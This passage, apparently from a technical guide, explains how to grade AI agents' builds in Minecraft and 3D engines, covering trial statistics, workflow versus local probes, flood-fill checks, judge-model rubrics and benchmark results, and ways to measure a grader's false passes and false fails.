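The escape rate depends on the length of the trial. If the risk is the same in every minute, a pen with a 10% escape rate over ten minutes has a 19% escape rate over twenty. A report that gives the number of trials but not their length is therefore hard to interpret.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent. If every copy of the world starts from the same state with the same sequence of random numbers, the cows will take the same walk 29 times, and the grader has effectively run one trial. If the grader continues in the same world without restoring it, a gate left open in one trial will affect the next. Putting 29 cows in one pen doesn't give 29 independent trials either, because the cows block and push each other.

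Trials can also share a condition that affects the result. Suppose the pen leaks in 20% of trials if the cows start near the log and never if they start at the far end. If the grader flips a coin once to choose the starting place for the whole series, the average leak rate is still 10%, but 29 trials will detect the leak only about half the time. Flipping the coin again before each trial restores the 95% chance of detection.

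According to the release notes for Minecraft Java Edition 1.21.5, a test can specify a maximum number of attempts and how many of them must succeed, and both are 1 by default. If the grader raises only the maximum, to three, one trial without a leak is enough to pass, and a pen that leaks in 10% of trials passes 99.9% of the time. The two settings should be equal for the pen, so that every attempt must succeed.

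### Testing one mechanism or the whole activity

The pen and door tests above are local probes, which test one mechanism on its own. A workflow probe tests a whole activity from start to finish, without resets or shortcuts. *Frontier3DBench* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds to grade 3D worlds that agents build in Unreal Engine, a program for making games. Its local probes may place fixtures, but its workflow probes may not use teleportation or resets.

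The local probes check that each mechanism is present, has an observable effect when used, and does not respond to a player who is out of reach. Placing fixtures lets the grader test one part even if another is broken. For example, if a pen's gate is stuck, the grader can place cows directly inside to test whether the fence holds them.

But placing the cows inside also means the probe doesn't test leading them in. A workflow probe can follow the pen's use plan, from leading two cows in from the field to feeding them ten minutes later, and require the player to go out again without losing any. Even if the fence holds and the gate opens, the cows may crowd around the wheat and one may slip out as the player leaves, a failure that neither local probe would find.

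This is also why the workflow rules forbid teleportation and resets. Moving an escaped cow back into the pen would hide the failure, and restarting after each mishap would repeat the test until the pen passed. Putting the cows in the field before the probe begins is allowed because they are part of the starting conditions.

Small weaknesses add up over a long activity. If each of five steps independently works 90% of the time, all five work only 59% of the time. Lin and colleagues found average scores of 83 out of 100 on tests of local mechanisms, but 30 on tests of workflows and the states they should produce.

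Their workflow score gives equal weight to the end state and to completing the whole route. The end state alone can mislead, because a condition like "two cows are in the pen" may already be true before the player does anything, if the agent left two cows there. Completing the route shows that the player could bring about the end state.

The two benchmarks differ on how much a grader may set up. Bai and colleagues' functional tests may not set a character's position or health directly, even to test a single rule, whereas Lin and colleagues allow fixtures in local probes. The stricter policy prevents a test from creating a situation that could never arise in play, but one broken step can make everything after it untestable. Bai and colleagues allow the player to jump to a given state in a separate part of their evaluation, where an AI agent plays the games. They label those moments "assisted"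 and treat them as evidence of what happens in that state, not that a player can reach it. A grader can label local probes the same way.

It makes sense to run the workflow probe first and note the step where it stops. If the player cannot get the cows through the gate, the later steps go untested. The grader can then place cows inside a fresh copy of the pen to test whether the fence is also faulty.

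## Checking the structure without running it

Releasing cows into a pen shows whether any got out during the test. A grader can also compute from the stored blocks whether there is any way out. This structural check takes a fraction of a second, gives the same answer every time, and covers every square of the pen, including an exit that a wandering cow might find in one trial out of a hundred. But the programmer has to write the game's rules into the check, and any mistake in them can make the answer wrong.

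### Filling the pen

The usual method is a flood fill, which marks every square that something could reach from a starting point. For example, a square pen seven blocks on a side, seen from above, has fence on the 24 squares around the edge and grass on the 25 squares inside. The program works as follows.

1. Mark the centre square and put it on a list.
2. Take the oldest square off the list and look at its four neighbours, to the north, south, east and west.
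3. Mark each neighbour that has no fence on it and no mark yet, and add it to the list.
4. Repeat from step 2. Report a leak as soon as a marked square lies outside the fence. If the list runs out first, report a closed pen.

The program takes the oldest square first, so the fill spreads evenly outward. Programmers call this breadth-first search. In the intact pen, it marks the centre, then 4 squares, then 8, 8 and 4, for a total of 25. By the time the list is empty, the program has checked neighbours 100 times, finding grass 80 times and a fence post 20 times.

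If the post in the middle of one side is missing, the fill reaches the gap on its third step from the centre and leaves the pen on its fourth. The program then reports a leak, even if a cow would rarely walk through the gap.

A gate should stop animals but admit players, so the grader can run the fill twice, once treating a shut gate as fence and once treating it as open ground. In a good pen, the first fill stays inside and the second reaches the outside.

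### A benchmark graded by rules alone

*MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) graded Minecraft construction entirely with rules of this kind. A civil engineering academic designed the tasks, and the team varied the dimensions, materials and wording to produce 723 instructions of 17 types, including foundations, bridges, igloos and wheelchair-accessible houses. Like the pen, most of these tasks have many correct answers, so the program tests requirements rather than comparing each building with a reference building.

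The program reconstructs the structure from the agent's log of placed and removed blocks. It then scores accuracy (material, shape and size), safety and planning. The planning score depends on the order in which the agent placed the blocks, so it measures the agent's actions rather than the finished structure.

To count rooms, the program takes a horizontal slice of the building at walking height, draws a box around it with a margin of one square, and flood-fills the box from its edge. Any empty squares that the fill doesn't reach are enclosed, and each connected group of them counts as a room. Nobody has to specify in advance where the inside is. For the seven-block pen, the box has 81 squares. The fill covers the 32 outside the fence and the posts take up 24, which leaves 25 enclosed squares that count as one room.

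Other searches test access. For a wheelchair-accessible house, the program looks for a route from inside to outside that stays on one level and has enough headroom. To test access to upper floors, it starts on the ground and allows steps of up to one block.

| Builder | Tasks that met every pass-or-fail rule |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 286 of 723 (39.6%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 277 of 723 (38.3%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 192 of 723 (26.6%) |
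| Llama 4 Scout | 3 of 723 (0.4%) |
| Two construction engineers | About 90% of a 25-task sample |

The four models, all from 2025, worked from text without seeing what they built. Their overall scores are low partly because one broken rule fails the whole task. GPT-5 mini passed 92.7% of the material checks but only 53.4% of the shape checks. The models did better when a task reduced to arithmetic. Given 56 planks and told to build the largest possible one-room cabin, they often found the best answer, which neither engineer did. It is a cube four blocks on a side with a hollow two blocks on a side (64 − 8 = 56).

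Lee and colleagues caution that a building that passes every rule may still be a poor one, but they treat a failure as proof of a clear violation. The room-counting rule, as written, can count structures that aren't rooms and miss ones that are. It examines a single layer, so it counts a roofless ring of blocks as a room, as well as a sealed chamber that nobody can enter. It misses a real room with an open doorway, because the fill enters through the doorway, and a round tower whose blocks meet only at their corners, because the fill also moves diagonally. These cases may have been rare in practice. The team compared the automatic scores with manual inspection, and the engineers passed 99.2% of the shape checks.

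Empty sites cause a different error. One safety rule requires every block to connect to the ground through other blocks, and a site with no blocks passes it. This may partly explain why Llama 4 Scout passed 77.8% of these checks but only 3.2% of the size checks.

The rule about the ground also differs from Minecraft's physics, which let a stone roof hang in mid-air, so running the game would never have exposed that fault. Lee and colleagues told the builders to assume that someone might construct the design in real life, so they wanted floating roofs to fail. They also calculated the stress in some structures. In one example, a model placed five columns under a roof so unevenly that the peak stress was about 140 megapascals, compared with 60 for a balanced layout. The stability score is the balanced layout's peak stress divided by that of the model's layout, or 0.43 in this case.

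### The missing corner

If the seven-block pen is missing only one corner post, the four-neighbour fill still classifies it as closed. The fill checks only 20 of the 24 posts, because the four corner posts do not share a side with any inner square.

When a fence is missing a corner post, whether an animal could get out there depends on the shape of the remaining fences. *Fence hitboxes are inconsistent*, an entry on the public bug tracker of Minecraft's developer, Mojang, describes the part of a fence that blocks movement as one to three plain boxes, depending on what the fence joins. The fences on either side of the missing post have nothing to join there, so each ends in a bare post.

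We can calculate the size of the gap if we assume that a post is 0.25 blocks wide and stands in the middle of its square. Four squares meet at the broken corner: the last inner square, the empty corner square and the two squares with posts. The nearest faces of each post are 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 blocks from the point where the squares meet. An animal collides as a box that does not rotate when the animal turns. If the box is centred on that point, it clears both posts as long as half its width is less than 0.375 blocks. An animal narrower than 0.75 blocks should therefore fit through diagonally. This figure is calculated, and anyone who can test the corner in the game does not need to rely on it.

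In Java Edition 1.19.2, chickens and rabbits are 0.4 blocks wide and a player is 0.6, so they fit. Adult cows, pigs and sheep are 0.9 blocks wide, so they don't fit. A calf is half as wide as an adult cow and fits, which matters if the owner wants to breed the cows.

Allowing the fill to move diagonally would detect the missing corner, but it would also report a leak in a stone pen with the same corner missing, where the full blocks leave no space between them. In general, the gap is 1 − p, where p is the width of the post or block on each side. The program should allow a diagonal step only if the animal is narrower than the gap.

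An animal that fits through a gap may still never use it. A long report on Mojang's tracker explains that creatures plan their routes square by square, while collisions follow the actual shapes. In one of its examples, a chicken could fit between two blocks but does not plan a route through the gap. The tracker lists a complaint about fence corner gaps as a duplicate of this report, which covers versions up to 1.16.3 and which Mojang marked "Won't Fix". Ellivers, in *Mobs cannot pathfind between walls and fences*, described similar behaviour in version 1.19.4: a chicken following a player who held seeds refused to enter a gap that was wide enough for it. ("Mob" is the game's word for a creature.)

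This makes an escape less likely but doesn't rule it out. mappings.dev's *WalkNodeEvaluator* lists a constant called SPACE_BETWEEN_WALL_POSTS in the game's code for planning walking routes, so some versions may allow for narrow gaps. Animals in a crowded pen also push each other, which could force a chicken through a gap it would not have chosen. The four-neighbour fill gives the right answer for adult cows, but to check a pen for chickens, the grader would have to release some inside and wait to see whether any get out.

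### Adding rules to the check

The log inside the fence needs a different correction. The program can give each square a height of 0 for grass, 1 for a log and 1.5 for a fence, and allow a step only if the next square is at most one block higher. The fill then crosses the fence by way of the log, and the program reports a leak.

That rule fits cows but not every animal. The wiki article *Fence* notes that spiders climb over fences and camels walk over them. Camels can step up 1.5 blocks, but Mojang's *Mobs with a minecraft:step_height attribute of 1.5 or greater* reports that other creatures still do not plan routes over a fence when a player gives them the same step height. A program that used only heights would wrongly predict that those creatures walk over fences.

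The rules also change between versions. Mojang's *When a fence makes a 90° angle* reports that in early tablet and phone editions, the corner of a fence blocked movement like a full block until the developers fixed it. Mojang's *Block collision box issues (mobs glitch through blocks and more)* describes a fault in versions around 1.8 in which the game did not update some collision shapes correctly and creatures passed through blocks. A flood fill of the stored blocks would not have detected this fault. The grader should therefore try a new check on a few pens with known faults, in the game version the agent used.

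### Contact, collision and stability in 3D objects

Outside Minecraft, built objects have curved surfaces and moving parts, and a part can touch its neighbour without being attached to it. In *LMBuild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 30 AI systems design 200 objects, such as desks, toilets and excavators. Their program divides each part into 4-millimetre cubes and runs three main checks on the structure.

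The connection check counts parts as attached only if they interlock, join like toy bricks, or have a joint declared by the builder within 2 centimetres of both surfaces. The instructions to the builders were looser and accepted parts whose surfaces touched. The score is the average of three quantities: the share of the volume in the largest connected group, a measure of how few groups there are, and the number of supported connections as a share of the minimum needed. For example, if a table has a top and four legs, and one loose leg makes up 5% of the volume, the quantities are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.75, and the table scores 82 out of 100. A grader who needs the table to stand on four legs should look at the separate quantities.

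The collision check looks for parts that occupy the same space. It ignores overlaps of 1 cubic centimetre or less, which can come from rounding. A larger overlap counts as a collision if it exceeds 10% of the smaller part, or 25% if the parts share a valid joint.

The program measures stability by calculating how easily the object tips over. Let d be the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the nearest edge of the base, h the height of the centre of mass, and H the object's total height. The object tips when it leans by more than arctan(d/h), or when a sideways push at the top exceeds d/H of its weight. A wardrobe 2 metres tall and 0.6 metres deep, with its centre of mass in the middle, has d = 0.3 and h = 1. It can lean about 17 degrees or withstand a push of 15% of its weight. The program scores both values against those of a real product. Liu and colleagues left out sliding,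 bending, impact, breakage and the strength of the joints.

A further check moves each jointed part through a series of positions and looks for obstructions. It uses 11 positions for full rotations and 8 for other movements. If an 80-centimetre door swings through a quarter turn in eight evenly spaced positions, its outer edge moves about 18 centimetres between positions, so the check could miss a narrow post standing in one of the gaps. Liu and colleagues describe this as a test of geometric feasibility, not a full simulation.

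GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest systems tested, scored 83 for connection, 96 for collision and 87 for stability. It scored only 19 on a separate simulation test of whether the objects could be operated, so a sound structure was far from enough to make them work.

### Functions that need the world to run

A structural check works best when the answer depends on how things are arranged at one moment. It works less well for water flow, timing and animal behaviour, where each state of the world affects the next.

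| Function | What the stored blocks can show | What requires running the world |
|---|---|---|
| The waterfall flows | There is a water source above a drop | Where the water spreads and when it settles |
| The button opens the door | The wiring connects the button to the door | Whether the door stays open long enough to walk through |
| The pen holds its animals | There is an exit wide and low enough for the animal | Whether an animal uses the exit, and how often |

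A program could calculate the flow of water by working out each tick from the one before, but its author would have to rewrite water rules that the game already implements correctly. In the lamp circuits that Zhou and colleagues tested, a program could trace the wiring and find the block of glass that stops the power. It could also add up the delays along a single line of repeaters. But if part of the circuit feeds back into itself, the program has to follow the signal tick by tick, as it would for water.

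Whether the grader needs to run the pen test depends on the pass rule. If the pen must have no exit, the flood fill is enough to fail it. If the animals must stay in for ten minutes, the grader still has to run the test, but can use the fill to decide where to start the cows. Starting them beside the log makes an escape easier to catch, but the escape rate will be higher than with random starts, so the grader should report the two rates separately.

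## Grading by appearance

To grade the style of the house or the beauty of the waterfall, the grader has to show pictures or video to people or a judge model. Either way, someone has to choose the views, decide what to ask about them and turn the answers into a score.

### How people judged the BASALT entries

The judges in the 2022 BASALT contest were 65 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. To qualify, a worker needed at least 10,000 completed jobs, an acceptance rate of at least 99%, and a score of at least 65% on a Minecraft quiz. Milani and colleagues published the judgments, which took 273 hours, in the BEDD dataset.

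1. The website chose one of the four tasks at random, then a pair of agents.
2. The judge read the instruction that the agents had received. Example videos of good attempts were available, with an explanation of what made them good.
3. The judge watched one video of each agent, side by side. Both agents had started from the same spot in the same world, so neither had an easier hill or village.
4. The judge answered direct questions about what each agent had achieved, such as whether it had made a waterfall.
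5. The judge answered comparative questions, such as which agent took the better picture of its waterfall. The options were left, right, draw and not applicable.
6. The judge chose the better agent overall, or declared a draw, and wrote at least 100 characters to justify the choice.

The dataset contains 3,049 of these judgments. Milani and colleagues excluded workers whose answers fell below their standards, such as those who gave the same answer every time.

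The judges received no instructions on how much each question should count towards the overall choice, so one judge might forgive a missing gate because the pen was in a good spot, while another might not. Their written reasons give some idea of how they weighed such things. One judge preferred an agent because it had managed to build a house, but complained that it had used the wrong type of block.

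### Turning choices into ratings

Each choice compares only two videos, but the organizers had to rank 17 players: the agents of the top 13 teams, a baseline agent trained to imitate people, an agent that acted at random, and two human experts. The organizers ranked them with TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft researchers developed for online games.

TrueSkill stores an estimate of each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. When a judge prefers one player, that player's estimate goes up and the other's goes down. The change is larger if the result is surprising or the estimates are still uncertain. A draw moves the two estimates closer together.

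The system assumes that a player's performance varies from one attempt to the next. If draws are ignored, the predicted chance that player A beats player B is

P = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where μ is a player's estimated skill, σ is the uncertainty, β is the typical variation between attempts, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Players usually start with μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, and β is 4.17. After one comparison between two new players, the winner has about 29.2 and the loser about 20.8. The predicted chance that the same player would win again rises from 50% to 76%. If the two had equal estimates and an uncertainty of only 1 after many comparisons, the same result would move each of them by about 0.13.

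Seventeen players form 136 possible pairs, but TrueSkill can rank two players whom no judge has compared, as long as they have opponents in common. The website also used the uncertainties in the ratings to choose pairs, favouring comparisons that would reduce those uncertainties most. This is one reason Milani and colleagues preferred TrueSkill to Elo, the chess rating system, which does not track uncertainty.

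| Player | Normalized TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 2.17 |
| GoUp, the winning team in 2022 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, another leading team | 0.13 |
| Baseline agent trained to imitate people | −0.32 |
| Random agent | −1.35 |

The lower-rated human was 1.44 points ahead of GoUp, which was 2.08 points ahead of the random agent. These ratings cover all four tasks, including the search for a cave, so they do not measure building alone.

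A rating is also relative to the other players. If every player built a leaking pen, one would still come first, so GoUp's rating of 0.73 doesn't show whether its pens held any animals. A grader who needs to pass or fail a pen should use the answers to the direct questions instead.

The random agent's scores can be used to check the judges. Milani and colleagues recommend confirming that it scores badly on everything except avoiding harm to the village, since an agent that achieves nothing rarely does much damage. If judges give its houses good marks for style, they are probably not paying attention.

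### The questions about the pen and the house

The form for the pen had ten questions besides the overall choice, and the form for the house had eight.

| Task | Question, in brief | Answer | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | Did the player harm the village? | Direct | Comparison of before and after, and the recording |
| Pen | Did the player build an enclosed space that animals could not escape from? (It may be empty.) | Direct | Function |
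| Pen | Does the pen contain at least two animals of the same type? | Direct | Stored facts |
| Pen | Does it contain only one type of animal? | Direct | Stored facts |
| Pen | Does it have a gate that lets players in and out? | Direct | Function |
| Pen | Is it next to a house? | Direct | Stored facts |
| Pen | Which player chose the better location? | Comparative | Function and looks |
| Pen | Which player searched for animals more effectively? | Comparative | The agent's actions |
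| Pen | Which player penned the animals more effectively? | Comparative | The agent's actions |
| Pen | Which player seemed more human-like? | Comparative | The agent's actions |
| House | Did the player harm the village? | Direct | Comparison of before and after, and the recording |
| House | Which player chose the better location? | Comparative | Function and looks |
| House | Which structure seemed most like a house? | Comparative | Looks |
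| House | Which player was better at removing or avoiding unnecessary blocks? | Comparative | Looks and the agent's actions |
| House | Which player made better use of the block types in the village's other houses? | Comparative | Stored facts |
| House | Which house better matched the style of the village? | Comparative | Looks |
| House | Which house was better-looking? | Comparative | Looks |
| House | Which player seemed more human-like? | Comparative | The agent's actions |

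Two of the pen questions are about function, but the judges had to answer them without testing anything. The videos they watched were also short. People recording demonstrations for BEDD took about two minutes on average to find the animals, build the pen and fill it. Agents had a five-minute limit, so their videos could show a finished pen for at most half the cow test's observation time.

In a note beside the gate question, the organizers told judges that jumping over the fence from a block did not count as a way out for players. A cow can also escape this way, but judges who saw a log beside the fence would have to work that out themselves.

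The house form has no question about whether anyone can get inside or whether the roof keeps out rain. The closest question is which structure seemed most like a house. Even a false door would probably help a house win on that question.

The videos also show the world from the agent's viewpoint, and a judge cannot turn the camera. If an agent leaves a gap in the far side of the fence and never walks round there, no judge will see the gap. The tour in the house task reduces this problem, but the pen task has no tour. A grader who has the saved world can take new pictures from chosen positions.

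BASALT was a contest between agents, so its organizers had reason to ask about the agents' behaviour. Someone grading only the finished pen can skip those questions, because an agent may search for cows clumsily and move like a machine but still build a good pen.

### Asking a judge model

Human judges have their own idea of what a village house looks like and can rewind a video when they miss something, but a judge model has only what the grader supplies. The procedure for the village house could be as follows.

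1. Load the saved world and take pictures from positions chosen in advance: one from each side, one from above, one inside, and one from the path with the neighbouring houses in view.
2. Write a rubric from the instruction before seeing any of the houses. A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a weight and a description of what earns each grade.
3. Add reference pictures of the village's existing houses.
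4. Remove anything that identifies the agent.
5. Have the model note what it can see that bears on each criterion, then give a grade.
6. Combine the grades using the weights.

Lin and colleagues followed this general approach in Frontier3DBench, which covers single objects, scenes and interactive worlds. Their evaluation program rebuilt each submitted project in a separate workspace and captured the views itself, rather than relying on the builder's own pictures. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, received the instruction, any reference images and the rendered views, and had to link each grade to something visible in those views.

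For objects and scenes, it graded each criterion from 0 (absent) to 4 (fully demonstrated). The visual fidelity score is V = Σ aⱼgⱼ/4, where gⱼ is the grade for criterion j and aⱼ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. Suppose a house rubric gives style a weight of 0.4 and gives materials, finished walls and roof, and position 0.2 each. If the grades are 3, 4, 2 and 3, in that order, the house scores (1.2 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.6)/4 = 0.75.

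The rubric should specify how closely a build has to match its references. In Frontier3DBench's reconstruction tasks, the reference image shows the object the agent has to reproduce, so any difference counts against the agent. For the village house, the rubric should describe the neighbouring houses as examples of the style, not exact targets, since the BASALT organizers welcomed small variations.

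Hiding the builder's identity was especially important in Frontier3DBench because the judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the 11 contestants. Removing the name prevents the judge from favouring work labelled as its own, but it may still recognize its own design habits. Astra came first in the interactive worlds, where the judge's grades make up 80% of the score. It also had the best score for spatial layout, which the evaluator measures partly by moving a character through the world, so favouritism alone cannot explain its lead.

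### Two earlier designs in Minecraft

In *MCU*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both to write the rubric and to apply it. For each task, the model writes criteria under six headings: task progress, action control, material usage, efficiency, error recognition and creative attempts. It then receives every 30th frame of the agent's video, looks for evidence on each criterion and chooses one of five grades, from "very poor" (0) to "excellent" (1). In preliminary trials, GPT-4o did worse when it scored videos without criteria written for the task.

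Minecraft video in this benchmark runs at 20 frames a second, and the judge sees one frame in 30, or one every 1.5 seconds. That is enough to follow a wall being built, but the judge could miss a door that opens for one second. Several of the grading criteria, such as efficiency and error recognition, are about how the agent worked. Task progress and material usage are the most relevant to the finished object.

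An average grade doesn't show how individual attempts went. On the waterfall task, the best of the four agents that Zheng and colleagues tested averaged 0.25 for task progress. An agent could get that average by building one excellent waterfall in every four attempts or by building a poor one each time. A grader should therefore keep the individual grades.

Zheng and colleagues tested the judge by having 20 experienced players compare pairs of videos of the same task. They measured how well GPT-4o predicted the players' choices using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and is 100 for perfect predictions. GPT-4o scored 85 on building tasks, while MineCLIP, an older model trained on Minecraft videos, scored 45. GPT-4o averaged 91.5 across the six headings.

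These results cover only the 236 pairs in which a player preferred one video. Zheng and colleagues left out pairs that players marked as tied or both bad, so the results do not show whether the judge can recognize two equally bad houses. They also collected 227 ratings of single videos. The correlation between GPT-4o's grades and the players' was 0.78 for task progress and 0.63 for creativity, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between players was 0.83 for task progress and 0.69 for creativity. Since players also agreed less about creativity, GPT-4o's lower correlation there is probably due in part to creativity being harder to agree on.

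In *MineAnyBuild* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the agent writes a blueprint listing the block at each position, and a program builds it in Minecraft. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scores the design on several aspects, and a weighted formula combines the scores. Wei and colleagues also had people evaluate creativity. A blueprint that the program cannot build scores zero.

The zero is reasonable, since there is no building to look at, but including it in the average mixes invalid blueprints with dull buildings. If half of an agent's blueprints fail and the rest score 6 out of 10, the agent averages 3, the same as an agent whose buildings all score 3. Wei and colleagues found that the smaller open models often scored low on creativity because their output was invalid, not because their ideas were poor. Reporting the share of valid blueprints separately, as they did, distinguishes the two problems.

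### How well Frontier3DBench's scores match human rankings

Lin and colleagues compared their automatic scores with the rankings of eight people. The 45 items in the study were 30 objects and 15 scenes that agents had to reconstruct from reference images. For each item, the raters saw the reference and four attempts in shuffled order, without the scores or model names. They ranked the attempts by faithfulness to the reference, which produced 360 rankings.

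The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau-b. Four attempts form six pairs. Without ties, tau is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, all divided by six. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. If two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring attempts, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tau-b adjusts for ties.

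| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean tau-b between automatic scores and a rater | 0.727 |
| Mean tau-b between two raters | 0.679 |
| Same attempt in first place | 79.2% (25% by chance) |
| Same order for all four | 44.7% (about 4% by chance) |

The scores therefore agreed with individual raters slightly more closely than the raters agreed with each other. Both raters' quirks and lapses of attention lower the agreement between them. A perfect ranking would have neither, so it should also agree with each rater more closely than the raters agree with each other. The scores' higher agreement does not mean that they were better than a careful person.

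The choice of attempts made the task easier. For each item, Lin and colleagues picked the highest- and lowest-scoring attempts and two spaced between them, with at least four points between neighbours. The mean tau-b was 0.793 on the 25 items where the scores spanned at least 30 points and 0.644 on the other 20. When a grader has to separate several good houses of similar quality, agreement is likely to be closer to 0.644 than to 0.793, or even lower.

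The study also tested the whole score, and the judge model's grade for visual fidelity makes up only a fifth of it. Half is a computed measure of image similarity, which compares structure, edges and colour with the reference. Object placement makes up another fifth, and fine detail the last tenth. The high agreement could therefore come mostly from parts other than the visual fidelity grade.

None of the 45 items was an interactive world, and the raters saw only still images. The study is good evidence that the scores reflect how closely an object or scene resembles its reference. It does not validate judgments about whether a gate opens or a pen holds its cows, because the raters could not assess this from still images. It also does not validate the judge's grades for how the worlds look, although the judge's grades dominate the worlds' scores. One of those grades is for whether mechanisms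 are visibly recognizable, and a water mill that doesn't turn could still meet that criterion.

### What the method does well

Appearance-based grading needs no task-specific code. The BASALT website used nearly the same page for a cave, a waterfall, an animal pen and a house, changing only the instruction, the examples and the questions. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,452 short Minecraft tasks, and their judge can write criteria in words for any of them. Programming a separate probe for each task would take a huge amount of work. One task, decorating a cave with items such as torches, poppies and flower pots, would also give a probe very little to test.

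Grading by appearance also works for designs that the grader did not foresee. The door test described earlier would find no entrance in a house that has an open archway instead of a door block, but a person looking at a picture of the house would see the archway at once. Similarly, a program that searches for fence blocks would miss a pen sunk two blocks into the ground, with bare earth for walls and a gate at the top of a ramp. A judge would at least know which structure to assess, though they might doubt that its earth walls hold cows.

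People and judge models can notice faults that nobody thought to test for. Wei and colleagues describe a model that built the Olympic rings overlapping wrongly instead of lying flat in one plane. A check that counted the rings and their colours would have passed them. In one of Frontier3DBench's editing tasks, an agent had to fit a bathtub to supports already in the scene, and left the tub standing apart from its feet. Anyone looking at the picture can see the gap, but a programmer would have to anticipate it to write a check for it.

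Judging the waterfalls in BASALT by appearance reveals more than a pass-or-fail test would. GoUp's agent made waterfalls nearly as reliably as the human experts, so it would have done well on a test for falling water. But the judges rated it well below the experts for its choice of location and the quality of its pictures.

A judge can report an unexpected fault only if the form has a place to write it. A model that grades style, materials and position may have nowhere to record that the house is standing in a pond. On the BASALT form, judges could report such faults in the written reason. A judge model's rubric can end with an open question about anything else that looks wrong. If the same fault keeps coming up, the grader can add a criterion or write a probe for it.

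## Measuring how often a grader is wrong

A grading method can accept an artifact that does not meet the requirement (a false pass), such as the pen with the log in it, or reject one that does (a false fail), such as a sunken pen whose earth walls hold cows. Making a method stricter usually removes some false passes and adds some false fails, so measuring its accuracy requires counting both, using a set of artifacts whose correct verdicts are already known.

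### Building the test set

The set should contain sound artifacts, copies of them with planted faults, and unusual designs that still meet the requirement. For the pen, it might include these six artifacts.

| Pen | Correct verdict | Method most likely to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain square fence with a gate and two cows | Pass | None; a failure here suggests the test itself is broken |
| The same pen with a post missing on the far side | Fail | Screenshots from the near side |
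| The same pen with a log against the inside of the fence | Fail | Screenshots, or a flood fill that ignores heights |
| The same pen with its gate buried under dirt | Fail | A probe that only releases cows |
| Fence of wood and nether brick, with a visible gap | Pass | Screenshots |
| Pit two blocks deep, with a gate at the top of a ramp | Pass | A program that searches for fence blocks |

The procedure is the same for any grading method.

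1. Build several plain artifacts that clearly meet the instruction.
2. Copy each one and plant a single fault in each copy. If the original passes and the copy fails, the fault is the likely reason.
3. Add unusual valid designs, preferably by people who have not seen the probe or the rubric.
4. Confirm each correct verdict by some other means than the method under test. For the pen with the log, a player can lure a cow over the fence with wheat.
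5. Shuffle the artifacts, remove their labels and grade them all more than once.
6. Count the false passes among the faulty artifacts and the false fails among the sound ones.

*WorldBench* (Bakshi, 2026) planted faults in this way. It asks AI models to write a program that displays a floating island made of cubes, with ten landscapes such as a jungle and a desert. Its grader reads the program and looks at the running world. Bakshi removed five features from a copy of one island. The code for three of them (cacti, mangrove roots and palms) stayed in the file but never ran.

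A judge that only read the code gave full credit for four of the five missing features. A judge that only saw fixed snapshots mistook drifting snow for a blizzard and credited only that feature. The combined grader gave full credit for the blizzard and half credit for the three features whose code remained.

The snapshots did best on this test, but planted faults reveal only false passes, so a judge that rejected everything would have done even better. In a separate comparison across five islands, close-up views showed 42 required features that the snapshots missed. Testing only with missing features would not have revealed this weakness.

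Bakshi also removed a volcano's ash but left that case out of the results. Other particles from an eruption could meet the requirement, and the volcano was still throwing out lava, so the grader was right to keep giving credit. A planted fault is useful only if it breaks the requirement. For example, a missing corner post makes a pen faulty for chickens but not for adult cows.

Of 32 features that Bakshi had not touched, 7 received a different verdict when graded again. Regrading unchanged artifacts shows how much variation to expect, so that the grader does not mistake it for the effect of a planted fault.

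### Adjusting the method without flattering it

When someone fixes mistakes in a grading method, the method will do better on the artifacts that prompted the fix, so the improvement has to be measured on other artifacts. In *RealityBench*, Perrault, Takiar and colleagues (2026) did this for a program that decides whether a computer-rendered photograph is acceptable proof of a repair or a solar panel installation. Six people rated a sample of the pictures. The team adjusted the program using 60% of the sample, then froze the program and ran it once on the rest.

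On the 95 remaining pictures with enough ratings and a clear majority, the program agreed with that majority 82% of the time. It accepted only 4 of the 62 pictures that most raters rejected (a false-pass rate of 6%), but it rejected 13 of the 33 that most raters accepted (a false-fail rate of 39%). A program that rejected every picture would have agreed with the raters 65% of the time, so readers can learn little from the agreement rate alone about which mistakes to expect.

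Some artifacts have no agreed verdict. One instruction asked for a photograph from about arm's length, and Perrault and colleagues treated camera distances from 1.5 to 3 metres as a gray zone. They did not score pictures whose verdict depended only on a gray zone. A pen whose gate a player can reach only by jumping would be a similar case if the grader had not yet defined "easily". Leaving out borderline cases makes a method look more accurate than it will be in use, so the grader should report how many there were (43 in RealityBench).

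### An example with 100 pens

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose cows can escape from 40 of 100 pens. The grader checks every pen in two ways, with a judge model that looks at screenshots and with a probe that releases cows.

| | Screenshots | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky pens passed, out of 40 | 30 | 4 |
| Sound pens passed, out of 60 | 57 | 54 |
| False-pass rate | 75% | 10% |
| False-fail rate | 5% | 10% |
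| Share of all passes that leak | 34% | 7% |
| Correct verdicts | 67% | 90% |

The judge model passes 87 pens, of which 30 (34%) leak. The probe passes 58, of which 4 (7%) leak. But the probe rejects 6 sound pens and the judge model rejects 3, perhaps because the probe's program cannot determine where the inside of an unusual pen ends. Since the probe makes 26 fewer false passes and 3 more false fails, grading from screenshots is the better choice only if rejecting a sound pen is more than about nine times as bad as accepting a leaky one.

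The false-pass rate and the share of passes that leak are easy to confuse. The first describes what happens to leaky pens. The other also depends on how many pens leak to begin with. If r is the share of pens that leak, a the false-pass rate and b the false-fail rate, then

share of passes that leak = ra / (ra + (1 − r)(1 − b)).

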